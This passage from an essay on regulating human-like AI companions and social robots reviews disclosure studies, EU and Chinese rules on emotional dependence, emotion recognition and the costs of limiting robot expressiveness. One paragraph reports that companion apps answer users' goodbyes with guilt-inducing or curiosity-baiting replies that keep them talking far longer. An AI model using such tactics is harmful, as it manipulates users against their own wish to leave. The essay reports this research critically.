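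Few people would mistake a plastic robot for a human being, so telling them it is a machine discloses little. Its makers can disclose more by explaining what it lacks. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), Caroline van Straten and colleagues tested this kind of disclosure with 144 children aged eight or nine, who met the robot Nao. Children who learned that the robot had no human-like intelligence, emotions or self-awareness saw it as less human-like and less alive than the others did, and trusted it less, but felt just as close to it.

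This is better evidence than Scassellati's demonstration of Cog's computers, because a comparison group met the same robot without the explanation. The explanations also differed, and children may find it easier to understand that a robot has no feelings than to work out what a screen of camera images implies about its mind. If the result holds for other robots, disclosure can help reduce overtrust but may have little effect on attachment.

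Disclosure can even put people at ease, as it did in the experiment with Ellie.

There is hardly any evidence about the effects of repeatedly reminding users that they are talking to a machine. In a Chinese-language analysis, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, assert that emotional dependence becomes much less likely once users clearly know this, but they cite no study. Research on Replika, which is openly an AI, casts doubt on their claim. In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts from a Replika forum and found that some users felt they had to attend to the companion's needs and emotions. A pop-up would give these users no new information, and it might upset a lonely user by reminding them in the middle of a difficult conversation that they are talking to a machine.

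Nobody appears to have published a trial of the two-hour or three-hour reminders. The closest evidence comes from gambling. In 2014 Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. About nine times as many sessions ended at that point as before the message was introduced, but these were only about 1% of the sessions that reached it. Companion companies could easily run a better test by randomly varying the reminders and measuring users' loneliness and dependence over several months.

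### Limits on exploiting attachment

Since February 2025 the EU has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. The ban applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It would clearly cover a toy that rewards a child for increasingly dangerous challenges, but it is less clear whether it covers an AI companion that makes its owner feel guilty about leaving.

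Companion apps often pressure users to stay when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and two colleagues examined 1,200 farewells in six popular apps. More than a third of the apps' replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such replies increased conversation after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. A few extra minutes of conversation are unlikely to count as significant harm, so the EU ban may not cover this tactic, even if it wastes a lot of time over a year.

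China's measures require providers to stop promptly when users ask to leave, whether with a click, a spoken command or a keyword, and forbid them from prolonging the conversation to hold users back. Of the rules on attachment, this one has the best evidence, because the experiments show that the tactic keeps people talking, although they did not measure how much better off users would be without it.

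The measures cover services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar uses that don't involve such interaction. They encourage companionship for older people and care for children, but impose several limits:

- Providers may not cater to users so excessively that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions.
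- They may not design a service with the aim of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or making them dependent.
- They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this kind.
- They must provide a mode for minors with time limits and regular reminders of reality, and let guardians block characters and restrict spending.
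- They must give older users guidance and prominent warnings about risks.
- If they close a service, they must tell users in advance or, where this is impossible, announce it promptly.

The last rule would have helped the families who had only days to prepare for losing Moxie, but it would not have kept the robot working.

The measures do not mention robots. They apply to "services", whereas the December 2025 draft covered "products or services". Duan and colleagues nevertheless think that an AI toy can fall under several Chinese rules at once, and Jing Daily's *AI toys are teaching Chinese Gen Alpha friendship* reports that companion robots now face the new limits. Dong and Wang want the measures to name products and AI pets. A toy that gets its replies from a company's server seems to provide a service in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the measures apply to a robot that runs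 entirely offline.

Sixth Tone reports that ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued companion features in their chatbots Doubao and Qwen on the day the measures took effect. Tencent had removed its own about two weeks earlier. The discontinued features had let people design a romantic partner or recreate a dead relative, according to Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026).

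Other chatbot companies then reported an influx of users from the two services, and ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months to move their data to another of its apps. At least some people therefore took their attachment to another service. Others may have felt the kind of loss that Replika's users described when their companions changed. To learn whether the measures reduced dependence, researchers would have to follow the same users before and after.

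The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts them at about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to about $30,000 if a violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which probably worries companies more.

### Reading and simulating emotion

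The EU also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers justified the ban partly on the grounds that such systems have a weak scientific basis, since expressions vary between cultures, situations and individuals. Barrett and her colleagues had made the same criticism. The ban does not seem to be based on any comparison of schools or workplaces with and without the technology, so its benefit is unknown.

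The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as images of a face or recordings of a voice. In a European school today, the chess-playing iCat probably could not read children's emotions from their faces, but it could still guess from the game that a child who had just lost a queen was disappointed.

Goodwin explains that, outside work and education, organisations that use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. This works less well in homes, because the Act does not place the duty on private users. A family's robot might therefore read a visitor's mood without anyone having a clear duty to tell the visitor.

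These rules do not stop a machine from displaying emotion. A robot tutor may look sad in class as long as it does not try to read sadness in a pupil's face. The distinction makes sense if the concern is accuracy, but it does not address Turkle's worry about machines that pretend to care.

IEEE 7014, a voluntary standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2024, covers "emulated empathy", which includes identifying, measuring, responding to and simulating emotional states. It would apply to both Ellie's "I'm sorry" and the program that detected the negative words. The standard guides developers through ethical questions during design and use, so it can lead them to consider a risk before a regulator would require them to. But there seems to be no published evidence that following it leads to better treatment of users.

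### Animal-like and abstract forms

Designers can also make a machine less human. The Haptic Creature, built at the University of British Columbia, is a furry robot that sits in a person's lap, resembles no particular animal and moves as if it were breathing. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touch-Centered Calming Interaction with a Social Robot* (2016), Yasaman Sefidgar and colleagues had 38 people stroke it. Their heart and breathing rates fell more when the robot was moving than when it was still, and they felt calmer. The fur was the same in both cases, so the movement probably caused the difference. The robot calmed people in a short laboratory session without words or a human face. The Glasgow volunteers' liking for animal faces also suggests that designers can give up human features without losing much appeal.

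People can still become attached to a robot with a simple form. In *What robots can teach us about intimacy* (2016), Gurit Birnbaum and colleagues had people describe a personal experience to a small desktop robot that did not look human. People were more willing to have the robot with them in stressful situations if it had responded with attentive movements and sympathetic text than if it had been unresponsive. In one of the two experiments, those with the responsive robot also felt better about themselves during a later stressful task. Much of this effect may have come from the text.

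Duan and colleagues suggest that people may project more emotion onto a machine without a body or face, because its appearance doesn't limit what they imagine. The grief of some ChatGPT users is consistent with this. To test this idea, researchers would have to give people the same companion with different bodies for several months.

### Expressions that report a real state

A stricter restraint is to let a machine express only states that it is really in. Kim Baraka, Stephanie Rosenthal and Manuela Veloso tested a simple version in *Enhancing human understanding of a mobile robot's state and actions using expressive lights* (2016). Their service robot used coloured lights to show, for example, that something was blocking its way, without imitating frustration. In an online study, the lights helped people work out what the robot was doing when the scene gave few other clues.

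Uncertainty is a more important state to report, because confident mistakes can harm people. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately than when it expressed none. Impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Slightly human wording can therefore reduce overtrust, perhaps more than impersonal wording does.

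This works only if the machine expresses doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer, people will probably learn to ignore the warning. The study also used text, so it does not show whether a doubtful expression on a robot's face would be as effective.

It isn't always obvious what counts as reporting a real state. A robot with a nearly empty battery could display a battery symbol, or it could droop and whimper. Both would be accurate, just as Kismet's tired look corresponded to a real number in its program. But the whimper would also make people feel sorry for the robot, and it would rank far above the symbol in claimed humanness on Babel and colleagues' four levels. The whimper isn't needed, because the symbol is enough to get someone to plug the robot in.

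### What restraint can cost

Some limits on imitating humans cost companies money without harming users. When Luo's chatbot identified itself, customers who would have bought only because they thought it was a person lost little. Other limits deprive users or society of something useful. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had about 700 people play a repeated game in which both players gain by cooperating but each can profit by cheating the other. They found that programs obtained more cooperation than real humans did when people thought the programs were human, but lost this advantage when people knew they were playing with a program.

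Removing expression can also make a robot a worse teacher. In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling* (2017), Jacqueline Kory Westlund, Breazeal and others had a robot read a picture book to 45 children with an average age of about five. Some heard a lively, emotional voice and others a flat one, while the robot's movements stayed the same. The children liked the robot about equally either way, but those who heard the lively voice concentrated more and followed the robot's story more closely when they retold it. Of the 34 children who retold it again four to six weeks later, those who had heard the lively voice also told longer stories.

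The researchers called the study exploratory, and a longer story does not prove that a child learned more. Still, a rule requiring robots to sound mechanical would probably have made this one less useful. Its voice expressed the emotion in the story, and it did not need to claim that it loved the children or would miss them. Laura's simulated bond, by contrast, did not lead to more exercise. Designers may therefore be able to drop many claims of affection with little loss to users, while keeping a lively voice or a helpful glance.
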